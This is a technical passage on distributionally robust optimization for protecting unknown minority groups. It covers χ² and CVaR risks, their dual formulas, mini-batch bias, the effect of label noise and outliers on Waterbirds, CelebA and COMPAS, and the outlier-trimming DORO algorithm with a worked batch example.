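λ_g^(t+1) = λ_g^(t) ν(R_g(θ^(t))) + b_g

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their risk rises, and b_g is the number of newcomers. A group with a high loss shrinks, so it counts for less in the next round's average, and ERM then serves it even worse. This can happen from a perfectly fair start. Suppose two equally large groups sit at −1 and 1, and the model picks one number θ with squared distance as the loss. ERM picks θ = 0, which treats both alike. With ν(x) = e^(−x), however, any small imbalance grows, and the only other resting points are the means of the single groups.

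Their remedy replaces the average loss in each round by

sup { E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] : D_χ²(Q‖P) ≤ r }, with D_χ²(Q‖P) = ½ E_P[(dQ/dP − 1)²]

Here Z is an example (x, y), P is the training distribution, r is the radius of the uncertainty set, and dQ/dP is the ratio of an example's likelihood under Q to its likelihood under P. Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which later papers include. They prove that if the resulting worst-case risk is low enough in every round, no group's share falls below the assumed minimum, so the protection lasts.

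In a simulation with two groups, one linear classifier was accurate for both, but the best classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. With ERM, one group became slightly smaller by chance, and in most runs accuracy on that group dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy on the smaller group stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, DRO classified 75% of minority examples correctly.

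The second experiment used autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard-American English, mixed in five proportions. Hashimoto and colleagues had 1,000 online workers retype tweets using one of the systems and say whether they would keep using it. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the majority slightly worse off. These figures come from a simulation based on the survey answers, not from observing users stay or leave over time. Each worker also represented the group whose tweets they retyped, regardless of their own dialect.

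Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the demographic groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### A family of divergences and its dual formula

The χ² divergence belongs to the Cressie-Read family, D_β(Q‖P) = E_P[f_β(dQ/dP)], where β > 1 and

f_β(t) = (t^β − βt + β − 1) / (β(β − 1))

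Setting β = 2 gives ½(t − 1)². The worst case over such a set looks hard to compute, since it ranges over infinitely many distributions, but it reduces to a search over a single number η. Write L for dQ/dP and (x)₊ for the larger of x and zero. Because L averages to one under P, every Q and every η satisfy

E_Q[ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + (E_P[L^β])^(1/β) (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^β\*])^(1/β\*)

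where β\* = β/(β − 1). The first inequality drops the negative terms, and the second is Hölder's inequality, which for β = 2 is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Averaging f_β(L) gives (E_P[L^β] − 1)/(β(β − 1)), so a radius of r means that E_P[L^β] is at most 1 + β(β − 1)r. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the best η turns the bound into an equality:

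R_β,r(θ) = min_η { c_β(r) (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^β\*])^(1/β\*) + η }, with c_β(r) = (1 + β(β − 1)r)^(1/β)

In this dual formula, examples with a loss below the threshold η have no influence on training. Above it, an example's weight is proportional to (ℓ − η)^(β\* − 1), so in χ²-DRO the weight rises linearly with the excess loss. If the radius is small enough, η lies below every loss and every example affects training. The χ² risk is then the mean loss plus √(2r × the variance of the loss), as Zhai and colleagues derive in *DORO*.

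### CVaR as the mean of the worst share

CVaR is the limit of the family as β goes to infinity. The constraint becomes dQ/dP ≤ 1/α, so no example can have more than 1/α times its normal weight, or 1/(αn) with n training examples. The weighted mean loss is greatest when the examples with the highest losses get this maximum weight. The weights reach a total of one after αn examples, so CVaR is the mean loss of the worst αn examples.

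Its dual formula is

CVaR_α(θ) = min_η { η + (1/α) E_P[(ℓ − η)₊] }

The slope of the expression in η is 1 − P(ℓ > η)/α, which is zero when a share α of the examples have losses above η. At that η, the expression equals the mean of the losses above η. If eight of ten examples have losses of 0.8 or less and the other two have losses of 1.5 and 2.5, CVaR at α = 0.2 is the mean of those two losses, 2.0. The formula gives the same value at η = 1.5, since 1.5 + 5 × (1.0/10) = 2.0.

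### Why both risks bound the worst group

Suppose every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data. For a group with share p, the distribution P_g gives each member 1/p times the normal weight and everyone else none. Since 1/p ≤ 1/α, P_g satisfies the cap and belongs to CVaR's uncertainty set. When α = 0.1, for example, no tenth of the data can have a higher mean loss than the worst tenth.

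For χ²-DRO, take any Q that satisfies the cap. Then L² ≤ L/α, so E_P[L²] ≤ 1/α, and

D_χ²(Q‖P) = ½(E_P[L²] − 1) ≤ ½(1/α − 1)

A χ² set with this radius thus contains CVaR's entire uncertainty set, which gives

max_g R_g(θ) ≤ CVaR_α(θ) ≤ R_χ²,r(θ) for r ≥ ½(1/α − 1)

Neither bound requires knowing the groups or their number, and the groups may overlap. Both apply to expected losses, not the losses on the training examples.

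Hashimoto and colleagues point out that the χ² bound is tight if everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loosest if a group with a low average loss contains a small number of people with high losses. Training then concentrates on those people and may neglect the group with the highest average loss.

### The radius for a group of 10%

*DORO* uses a larger radius than the one above, r = ½(1/α − 1)². For α = 0.1 this is 40.5, while a group with exactly that share of the data has a divergence of 4.5. The radius is larger because the proof applies the group's value of (dQ/dP − 1)², which is (10 − 1)² = 81, to all the data. The value outside the group is 1, so the exact divergence is ½(0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1) = 4.5.

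The shortcut also fails if α is above ½, because (0 − 1)² is then larger than (1/α − 1)². For example, if a group with 80% of the data has a loss of 1 and the rest has a loss of 0, the formula gives a radius of 0.031 and a χ² risk of 0.9, which is below the group's risk of 1. Disjoint groups avoid the problem, since the smallest of several cannot contain more than half the data.

With a radius of 40.5, the uncertainty set contains every subset whose share s of the data satisfies ½(1/s − 1) ≤ 40.5, which means s is at least 1/82, or 1.2%. Someone who wants to protect groups of 10% therefore ends up training for groups an eighth of that size. The gap widens for smaller groups. If α is 0.85%, the share of blond men in CelebA, the set includes distributions concentrated on as few as 13 of the 162,770 training images.

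Suppose the losses in every group follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Losses then vary widely across examples, but every group has the same average loss, so the true worst-group risk is 1.

| Objective, α = 0.1 | Smallest subset the set contains | Risk in this case | Share of examples with any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 10% | 3.3 | 10% |
| χ²-DRO, r = 4.5 | 10% | 3.6 | 20% |
| χ²-DRO, r = 40.5 | 1.2% | 5.7 | 2.4% |

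All three overstate the risk because none distinguishes a badly served group from scattered hard examples. The larger radius increases the overstatement and leaves 2.4% of the data to determine the model. Gradients from such a small tail are noisier, and mislabelled examples also collect there.

Hashimoto and colleagues' version is even more pessimistic, because they define the divergence without the factor ½ but use a dual formula that assumes it. At α = 0.1, their multiplier is √163 ≈ 12.8, compared with √82 ≈ 9.1 in *DORO* and only √10 ≈ 3.2 for the smaller radius. Comparing values of r or α across papers therefore requires checking which convention each uses.

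Duchi and Namkoong regard the choice of divergence and radius as an open problem. They show that every risk in the family is a worst-case mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so a radius does not correspond to a single group size. They suggest two ways to tune these settings. One is to sort the training examples by target value, split them into five equal groups, hold out 20% of each, and choose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst held-out part. The other is to tune on a small sample from a subpopulation known to fare worse than average. Both worked well in their simulations, with a moderate loss in average performance, but neither gives any guarantee for groups that have not been identified.

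The choice of divergence also affects how much data training needs. Duchi and Namkoong prove that the excess worst-case risk shrinks as n^(−1/2) for χ²-DRO, up to a logarithmic factor, but only as n^(−1/3) for β = 1.5, which has a larger uncertainty set. Reducing the excess risk tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data for β = 1.5, compared with about 100 times for χ²-DRO. No other method can do substantially better in the worst case.

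### Training on small batches

ERM can use small batches because the mean loss of a random batch is, on average, the mean loss of the whole dataset. CVaR computed on a small batch, however, is too low on average. Suppose a tenth of all examples have a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, so that CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. In a batch of ten, CVaR is the single highest loss. About 35% of such batches contain no example with a loss of 1, so the average estimate is 0.65. It rises to 0.88 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000.

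On average, the mini-batch estimate of the robust loss does not exceed the true value. The dual formula minimises over η separately for each batch, and the average of these minima cannot exceed the minimum for a single η used on all the data.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse the direct method despite this bias:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
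2. Find the weights within the uncertainty set that make the weighted mean loss of the batch as high as possible.
3. Take a gradient step on that weighted loss.

For CVaR, the second step selects the worst αn examples in the batch. For χ²-DRO, it gives all the weight to the single worst example whenever ½(n − 1) ≤ r. With the *DORO* radius for α = 0.1, this happens in every batch of up to 82 examples.

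*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) restates Levy and colleagues' bounds on the bias with explicit constants. For batch size n and largest possible loss M, the bias is at most M/√(αn) for CVaR and 2M√(1 + 2r)/√n for χ²-DRO. The bound falls to a tenth of M at a batch size of 1,000 for CVaR with α = 0.1, 4,000 for χ²-DRO with r = 4.5, and 32,800 for χ²-DRO with r = 40.5. These are worst-case guarantees, and much smaller batches often suffice.

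The variance of the gradient falls as 1/(αn) for CVaR. For χ²-DRO with a fixed radius, Levy and colleagues construct cases in which the variance stays on the order of r however large the batch is. They therefore prefer to subtract a penalty λD_χ²(Q‖P) from the expected loss instead of limiting the divergence. The penalised version's bias shrinks as 1/(λn), and since users seldom know the right radius, they lose little by tuning λ directly.

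For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within δ of the optimum is on the order of 1/(αδ²) for CVaR and r/δ³ for χ²-DRO with a fixed radius r, up to logarithmic factors. Neither count depends on the size of the dataset. The χ²-DRO count is nine times as high for r = 40.5 as for r = 4.5.

These rates rely on a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator, which usually draws a small batch and occasionally a large one. It corrects the small-batch gradient by adding the difference between the gradient on the whole batch and the average of the gradients on its two halves, scaled up according to how rarely a batch of that size is drawn. On average, the result equals the gradient of a large batch but takes a fraction of the computation. In the experiments, though, the estimator's high variance made it slower than plain batches.

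Hashimoto and colleagues avoid the bias differently, by fixing η and minimising E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]. This is an ordinary average, so every batch gives an unbiased gradient, but they need a separate training run for each η they try.

Levy and colleagues tested their methods by training linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks. One task was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and the other combined 60,000 handwritten digits with 600 typed ones. Batches larger than ten caused little error, except for χ²-DRO with a fixed radius on the digits. Training on the full dataset at each step took 9 to 36 times more computation than training with batches of 50 to 5,000.

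Compared with ERM, DRO cut the loss on the worst subgroup of digits by 17.5% to 27% with a negligible effect on the average, but it raised that subgroup's accuracy only slightly. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, the loss fell by 5% to 10% and accuracy rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

### The objection from classification error

DRO improves the loss more than the accuracy, which fits an earlier result. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove that divergence-based DRO prefers the same classifiers as ERM if the loss is classification error itself, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

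All mistakes have the same loss, so the worst-case distribution shifts as much weight as the constraint allows from correct to incorrect examples, and the worst-case error depends only on the overall error rate e. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that for CVaR it is min{1, e/α}. For χ²-DRO it is e + √(2r e(1 − e)), until this reaches 1 at e = 1/(1 + 2r). Both rise with e until they reach 1, so the classifier with the fewest errors overall also has the lowest worst-case error. Classifiers whose worst-case error is 1 all score the same, even if their overall error rates differ. With r = 40.5, this happens to every classifier with an overall error rate above 1.2%.

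For example, among the CelebA models trained with a strong penalty, ERM made fewer errors overall than Group DRO (4.2% against 6.5%) but misclassified most blond men. The CVaR of the classification error at α = 0.1 is 0.42 for ERM and 0.65 for Group DRO, so this criterion favours the ERM model. Lowering α to the true share of blond men makes both values 1.

This first theorem holds for any model class, on both the training sample and the full distribution, but it requires deterministic classifiers, so Zhai and colleagues use a randomised ensemble instead. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every example. Choosing one at random for each prediction still gives 90% average accuracy, but no example has an expected error above 0.2, so CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for any of the classifiers alone. The method trains such an ensemble by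 boosting, with each new classifier concentrating on examples that the earlier ones got wrong. It helps a real group only if the classifiers fail on different people, so it would not help blond men whom all five misclassify.

Classifiers are usually trained on substitutes for classification error, such as the logistic and cross-entropy losses, because classification error has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers these substitutes. It assumes that the divergence function is differentiable, that the true distribution is known, and that the model can represent any function. Under these conditions, some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. The theorem as stated does not cover CVaR, because CVaR's divergence function jumps from zero to infinity.

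These assumptions are strong, but their third theorem drops most of them. For any model with a single real-valued output, including a deep network, a stationary point of DRO (a point with zero gradient) is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. For χ²-DRO, the steeper loss is proportional to (ℓ − η)₊², the function that Hashimoto and colleagues minimise. ERM with a steeper loss can produce a different classifier from ERM with the original loss, so DRO and ordinary ERM are not equivalent. But minimising the steeper loss still fits the model to the training distribution, and it makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

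How much reweighting changes the classifier depends on the model's capacity. A model that can represent any function can give the best answer for each input separately, and reweighting the inputs does not change that answer. A linear model often has to compromise between groups, and the weights determine which groups it fits worse, as in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation. Large networks are closer to the first case, especially if they fit every training example.

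Hu and colleagues' experiments show that limited model capacity is not enough for DRO to outperform ERM. They trained linear models on eight datasets with DRO based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another member of the Cressie-Read family, and tested them under changes in the proportions of classes or subclasses. DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons and a higher worst-case error in nine. However, with their fixed radius of 0.5, the uncertainty set includes the distribution of a single group only if that group makes up at least 61% of the data, so the tests involve moderate changes in proportions, not a small group on its own.

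In more recent results on CivilComments, however, CVaR did not return the ERM classifier. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 23.0% for CVaR, averaged over 20 runs, compared with about 2% for ERM. An extension of Group DRO that used the group labels reached 51.6%, at nearly the same average accuracy as CVaR (82.8% against 83.5%).

Hu and colleagues attribute the weakness to an uncertainty set that lets every example have its own weight. They propose letting users divide the data into categories and assuming subpopulation shift between them. All examples in a category then share one weight, whether or not they are classified correctly, and the equivalence with ERM no longer holds. This version had the lowest worst-case error in eleven of the twelve comparisons. It requires group labels again, although some methods try to infer the groups instead.

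In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) train without group labels by minimising the worst-case loss over all subpopulations of a given size that differ in their inputs x, while the relation between x and y stays fixed. An example's weight can therefore depend on its input but not on whether its label disagrees with the model, so identical inputs with different labels get equal weight. The assumption suits groups that are recognisable from the input, such as blond men in photographs. The method doesn't protect groups in which the same input should get a different label than it does elsewhere.

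## How outliers damage DRO and how to recognise it

CVaR and χ²-DRO find neglected groups by their high loss, but a wrong label also produces a high loss. An outlier is a training example that does not come from the clean distribution, such as a photograph of a dark-haired man labelled blond. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time.

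A model that has learned to recognise hair colour will predict the correct colour for a mislabelled photograph, so the loss on that photograph stays high while the losses on correctly labelled ones fall. Members of a neglected group usually share some feature, and learning it lowers the loss for all of them. Randomly mislabelled examples share no such feature, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one.

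Suppose 1% of the examples are mislabelled, and these all have the same high loss while the rest all have the same low loss. ERM gives the mislabelled examples 1% of the total weight, and CVaR with α = 0.1 gives them 10%. χ²-DRO gives them 31% with a radius of 4.5, and 91% with a radius of 40.5, which Zhai and colleagues use for α = 0.1.

### The COMPAS experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested this explanation on COMPAS with a two-layer network:

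1. Train the network with ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO on all 5,049 records, and plot the loss and the test accuracy during training.
2. Train a network with ERM, remove the 200 records with the highest loss, and start again from a fresh network. Five rounds remove 1,000 records.
3. Train with all three methods on the remaining 4,049 records.
4. Flip 20% of the remaining labels at random and train with all three methods again.

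On the full data, both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Their DRO loss still fell steadily on both training and test data, so Zhai and colleagues rule out optimiser failure and blame outliers. After they removed the outliers, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. Flipping labels then harmed ERM only slightly but made both DRO methods unstable again and much less accurate.

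They also measured the instability on CelebA, as the standard deviation of test accuracy from epoch to epoch.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| χ²-DRO, α = 0.3 | 8.9 | 19.1 |

Worst-group accuracy varies a lot even with ERM, so jumps in it alone are weak evidence of a problem. Average accuracy is the better signal because it varies little with ERM but widely with DRO.

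### Unpredictable outcomes produce the same symptom

The label-flipping experiment shows that wrong labels alone can make DRO unstable, but they may not have caused the instability on the original data. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their removal procedure may discard good examples and keep some outliers.

On COMPAS, the removal probably discarded many good records. ERM classifies only about 69% of the test records correctly. If its training accuracy was similar, it misclassified about 1,565 training records, and most of the 1,000 removed records were probably among them. Many of these may be correct records of people whose outcomes the model failed to predict. Some may belong to a minority group on which the model performs poorly, the kind of group DRO should protect. Zhai and colleagues do not report which groups the removed records came from, or what happens after removing 1,000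 records at random.

A rough calculation shows that DRO could become unstable on COMPAS even if every label were correct. Suppose all defendants have identical features, 69% of them have the majority outcome, and the model gives that outcome a probability p. With α = 0.5, the value Zhai and colleagues chose for COMPAS in their main experiments, the CVaR of the cross-entropy loss is 0.87 when p matches the true frequency of 0.69. It is lowest at p = 0.5, where every defendant has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. At that point, a tiny change in the parameters can flip many predictions while barely changing the loss.

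In this simplified setting, the best p is 0.5 whenever the minority outcome's share exceeds α/2, which is 25% here. Removing 1,000 misclassified records would lower that share to about 14% and move the best p to 0.72. Then flipping a fifth of the labels would raise the share to 28% and return the best p to 0.5. The calculation reproduces all three stages of the experiment, but real defendants are not all equally predictable, so it shows only that there is a serious alternative to the outlier explanation.

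Training losses alone can't show whether high-loss examples are errors or a real minority group. Zhai and colleagues prove this with an example with two candidate models. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose model A has a loss of 0 on 99% of the data and 10 on the other 1%, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. At α = 0.1, CVaR is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. B is the better choice if the 1% are real people, but A is perfect on the clean data if they are errors. The training data are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a person checking the labels.

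### The wrong labels in Waterbirds

Group DRO is less sensitive to single outliers because it weights whole groups by their mean loss. But its smallest groups contain few examples, so a modest number of errors can change what they represent.

Waterbirds takes its labels from a list of species, so one wrong entry mislabels every photograph of that species. The original list classes three landbirds as waterbirds: the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark. Jo, Kim and Chae corrected these entries in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, and its average accuracy from 92.7% to 94.7%.

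The correction changes the test labels as well as the training labels, so this comparison does not isolate the damage to training. The bird photographs cover 200 species in 11,788 images, so three species account for roughly 177 images, or nearly 7% of the 2,663 labelled as waterbirds. If those images are spread evenly, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on "waterbirds" over land with the original labels. Correcting the test labels alone could therefore explain much of the 3.5-point gain.

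The error still appears in a species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which lists all three species as waterbirds. Anyone comparing published Waterbirds results should check which labels each paper used, since a three-point difference may come from the labels.

### Experiments with added label noise

Adding label errors deliberately gives clearer evidence, because the experimenter knows which labels are wrong and can keep the test labels clean. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports Group DRO's results, averaged over three runs, after up to 30% of the training labels were flipped.

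In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) tested methods that retrain only a network's last layer. One upweights examples by group size, so the weights do not depend on the loss. Another, SELF, retrains on the misclassified examples with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy at each share of flipped labels.

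| Method | Dataset | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, whole network | Waterbirds | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Group DRO, whole network | CelebA | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| Group DRO, whole network | CivilComments | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |
| Upweighting, last layer | Waterbirds | 91.6 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| Upweighting, last layer | CelebA | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
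| SELF, last layer | Waterbirds | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SELF, last layer | CelebA | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

SELF collapses on Waterbirds because the examples it selects are mostly mislabelled members of the large groups. Stromberg and colleagues explain that training with a noise-resistant loss does not help, because a good model's predictions still differ from the wrong labels, so SELF still selects those examples.

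The large drop for Group DRO may be due to the group sizes. Groups in these datasets combine a label with an attribute, so if an algorithm forms them from the recorded labels, flipping an example's label also moves it to another group. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels moves about 350 landbirds on land into the "waterbirds on land" group, where only about 50 genuine waterbirds remain, so about 87% of the group are landbirds. A correct classifier would have a very high loss on this group, and Group DRO would give the group more and more weight.

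The two sets of experiments do not fairly compare Group DRO with upweighting. Stromberg and colleagues start from a network trained on clean labels and retrain it on half of the validation set, where the groups are less unequal. With the same 10% noise, only about 28% of the Waterbirds examples labelled "waterbirds on land" in that set would actually be landbirds. Training the whole network on noisy labels is harder. At 30% noise on Waterbirds, Stromberg and colleagues' correction method, kNN-RAD, reaches 86.9% in their experiments but only 68.9% in *Optimal Transport Reweighting*, where the noise affects all of training.

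That paper proposes a competing method and gives no results for ERM under noise, so it does not show how much of the damage is specific to Group DRO. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that label noise also harms ERM by making it rely more on spurious correlations. In their synthetic experiments, domain generalisation algorithms resisted label noise better than ERM, but this did not necessarily make them more accurate on real benchmarks.

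Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many, so a low overall error rate does not rule out serious damage. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* also describes a test that flips labels only in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, flipping 60% of the minority labels changes about 144 of the 4,795 labels, or 3% of the data. The worst-group accuracy of kNN-RAD was 88.1% with 10% of the minority labels flipped, but 7.5% with 60% flipped.

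A small set of reliable labels offers some protection. AFR, a method that gives more weight to high-loss examples, lost only 2.9 points on CivilComments at 30% noise, after tuning on a clean validation set had led to nearly equal weights. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns its weights from a clean set with group labels. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels in the remaining data were wrong, and the paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the clean set.

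Theory for Group DRO under label noise covers much simpler models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and Diakonikolas, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a single neuron with squared loss when labels are arbitrarily corrupted. The learned neuron's worst-group loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, so it may still be well above the optimum.

### Wrong group labels

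The attribute that defines a group can be wrong even if the class label is right. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse this case for two classes and two attribute values. Each of the two minority groups has a share π₀ of the data. If a share p of the attribute labels is wrong, the recorded share of each minority group becomes

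π₀^(p) = (1 − p)π₀ + p(½ − π₀)

With π₀ = 2% and p = 5%, this is 1.9% + 2.4% = 4.3%, so more than half of the examples in each recorded minority group belong to a majority group. Downsampling all the recorded groups to equal size should give each minority group 25% of the data, but its true share is only about 11%, or 7% at p = 10%.

For a linear classifier with squared loss, infinite data and symmetric group distributions, Stromberg and colleagues prove that upweighting and downsampling have the same worst-group accuracy. As the proportion of wrong attribute labels rises to 50%, this accuracy falls smoothly to that of ERM, which is unaffected by the errors because it does not use the attribute. In their experiments on several public datasets, RAD, a method that does not use group labels, beat methods that rely on them once 5% of the attribute labels were wrong.

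RAD upweights the examples that a heavily penalised linear model misclassifies, treating them as minority examples. This makes it vulnerable to wrong class labels instead of wrong group labels. In tests with flipped class labels, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 91.2% to 19.5% at 30% noise. Knowing whether the class labels or the group labels are less reliable therefore helps in choosing between such methods.

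### Checks on a real dataset

The easiest check is to plot average accuracy and the training objective after every epoch, next to an ERM run with the same network and batch size. If average accuracy swings by several points while the DRO loss keeps falling, outliers are one possible cause. In a two-class task, a CVaR loss that settles near 0.69 suggests that the model is predicting close to 50% for many examples. Small batches can also cause swings because few examples determine each step, and repeating the run with larger batches helps to check for this.

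The COMPAS procedure becomes more informative with a control run that removes the same number of examples at random, and with a count of the removed examples by group wherever some group labels exist. If a small group loses a much larger share of its examples than the others, the procedure may be removing the people DRO is meant to protect. The test set must stay untouched throughout.

Inspecting the highest-loss examples by hand gives the most direct evidence. The losses should come from a model that did not train on those examples, since a large network may have memorised any wrong labels. One way to get these losses is five-fold cross-validation. Reviewers should assign their own label before seeing the recorded one, then note whether each example is mislabelled, ambiguous, or correct but unusual. If most are correct but unusual, that is a reason to keep them.

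Some labels need an expert to check them. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes many wrong labels among weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets, and the researchers needed a specialist to sort them out.

Checking only high-loss examples overstates the overall rate of label errors, so a random sample is needed as well. If 3 of 300 randomly sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Small groups need their own samples because a few errors concentrated in one group can do a lot of damage.

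For datasets too large to inspect, a program can flag each example whose label differs from that of most of its nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation. With 20% of labels flipped, one round of relabelling examples to match their neighbours corrected most of the errors in the image datasets of Stromberg and colleagues. The method works less well if a class forms several separate clusters, and it failed badly in the test with errors confined to minority groups. A person should review flagged examples from small groups instead of letting the program relabel them automatically.

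The test labels of the worst group need the same care. In CelebA, the 180 test photographs of blond men are few enough to check individually.

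## DORO: the objective, the algorithm and its guarantees

DORO handles outliers during training, whereas checking suspicious examples by hand takes time and has to happen beforehand. At every step, DORO leaves out the small share of examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. Zhai and colleagues proposed DORO in answer to Hashimoto and colleagues' open question.

### Contaminated data and the DORO risk

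DORO uses a standard description of contaminated data from the statistician Peter Huber. The training examples come from the mixture

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

where P is the clean distribution, P̃ is any distribution at all, and ε is below ½. Each training example is therefore an outlier with probability ε, independently of the others.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses a stronger contamination model, in which an adversary inspects a clean sample and then replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary points. In CelebA, an adversary with ε = 0.005 could replace more than half of the blond men. DORO's guarantees assume Huber's model, which only mixes outliers into the data.

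The aim is a low worst-group risk on P, but the learner only sees P_train. If the outliers were known, one could remove them and apply DRO to what remains. The DORO risk instead takes the lowest DRO risk over all ways of removing a share ε:

R_r,ε(θ; P_train) = inf_P′ { R_r(θ; P′) : P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃′ for some distribution P̃′ }

Here R_r is the ordinary DRO risk, such as CVaR or the χ² risk. Training minimises the DORO risk over θ. The clean distribution P is one of the candidates for P′, so a model's DORO risk never exceeds its DRO risk on the clean data. DORO equals DRO when ε = 0. With α = 1, CVaR-DORO is the mean loss after the removal.

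Nobody knows the true share of outliers, so the user has to choose ε. A value above the true share still fits Huber's description. If 0.5% of the data are outliers and the user sets ε = 0.01, the removed 1% can consist of the outliers and an equal amount of clean data. The guarantees below still hold, but they weaken as ε grows. If ε is too low, some outliers must remain.

### Why the best removal drops the highest losses

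For a fixed model, the DRO risk depends only on how the losses are distributed, and lowering some of them never raises it. Removing a share ε and rescaling the rest can increase the weight of any example by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε). Every allowed P′ therefore satisfies, for every loss level t,

P′(ℓ ≤ t) ≤ min{1, P_train(ℓ ≤ t)/(1 − ε)}

The left side is the share of the remaining data with a loss of at most t, so a larger share means lower losses. Removing the ε fraction of the data with the highest losses attains the bound on the right for every t, so no other way of removing an ε fraction can give a lower DRO risk, whichever divergence in the Cressie-Read family is used.

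The dual formula from DRO then applies to the remaining data:

R_r,ε(θ; P_train) = min_η { c_β(r) (E[(ℓ − η)₊^β\* | at least a share ε of the data has a higher loss])^(1/β\*) + η }

This assumes that no losses are tied at the cut-off. If some are, the exact formula keeps part of the weight of the tied examples. Zhai's thesis prints the inequality in the condition backwards, which would remove the lowest losses.

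For CVaR, the result is the mean loss of a band of examples. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, DORO discards the top 1% of losses and CVaR averages the highest tenth of the remaining 99%, so the band runs from the top 1% to the top 10.9%.

### The algorithm

Zhai and colleagues approximate this objective on small batches. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
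2. Sort the losses from highest to lowest and drop the first ⌊εn⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. On the remaining losses, find the η\* that minimises F(θ, η) = c_β(r) [ (1/(n − ⌊εn⌋)) Σ_kept (ℓ_i − η)₊^β\* ]^(1/β\*) + η.
4. Hold η\* fixed and take one gradient step on θ to reduce F(θ, η\*).

The third step is a search for the best value of a single number, η. Zhai and colleagues use Brent's method, which takes fast interpolation steps when they work and slower, safer ones when they don't. CVaR doesn't need a numerical search, because one of the sorted losses is always an optimal η.

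DORO chooses which examples to drop in each batch, so it can use an example again after dropping it. Unlike the removal procedure on COMPAS, it discards no data permanently, needs no retraining, and works when data arrive in a stream. Its design follows an iterative trimming algorithm that provably converges to the right answer on a few simple problems.

### A batch of ten examples

Suppose the losses in a batch are 9.0, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. CVaR is the mean of the three highest losses, (9.0 + 2.4 + 2.0)/3 = 4.47.

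CVaR-DORO first drops 0.1 × 10 = 1 example, the one with a loss of 9.0. The worst 30% of the remaining nine is 2.7 examples, so the calculation uses the next two losses in full and 0.7 of the one after:

(2.4 + 2.0 + 0.7 × 1.6)/2.7 = 2.04

The dual formula gives the same result at η\* = 1.6, since 1.6 + (0.8 + 0.4)/(0.3 × 9) = 2.04. The table shows the weight each method gives each example. The χ² columns use the radius from *DORO*, which is 2.72 here.

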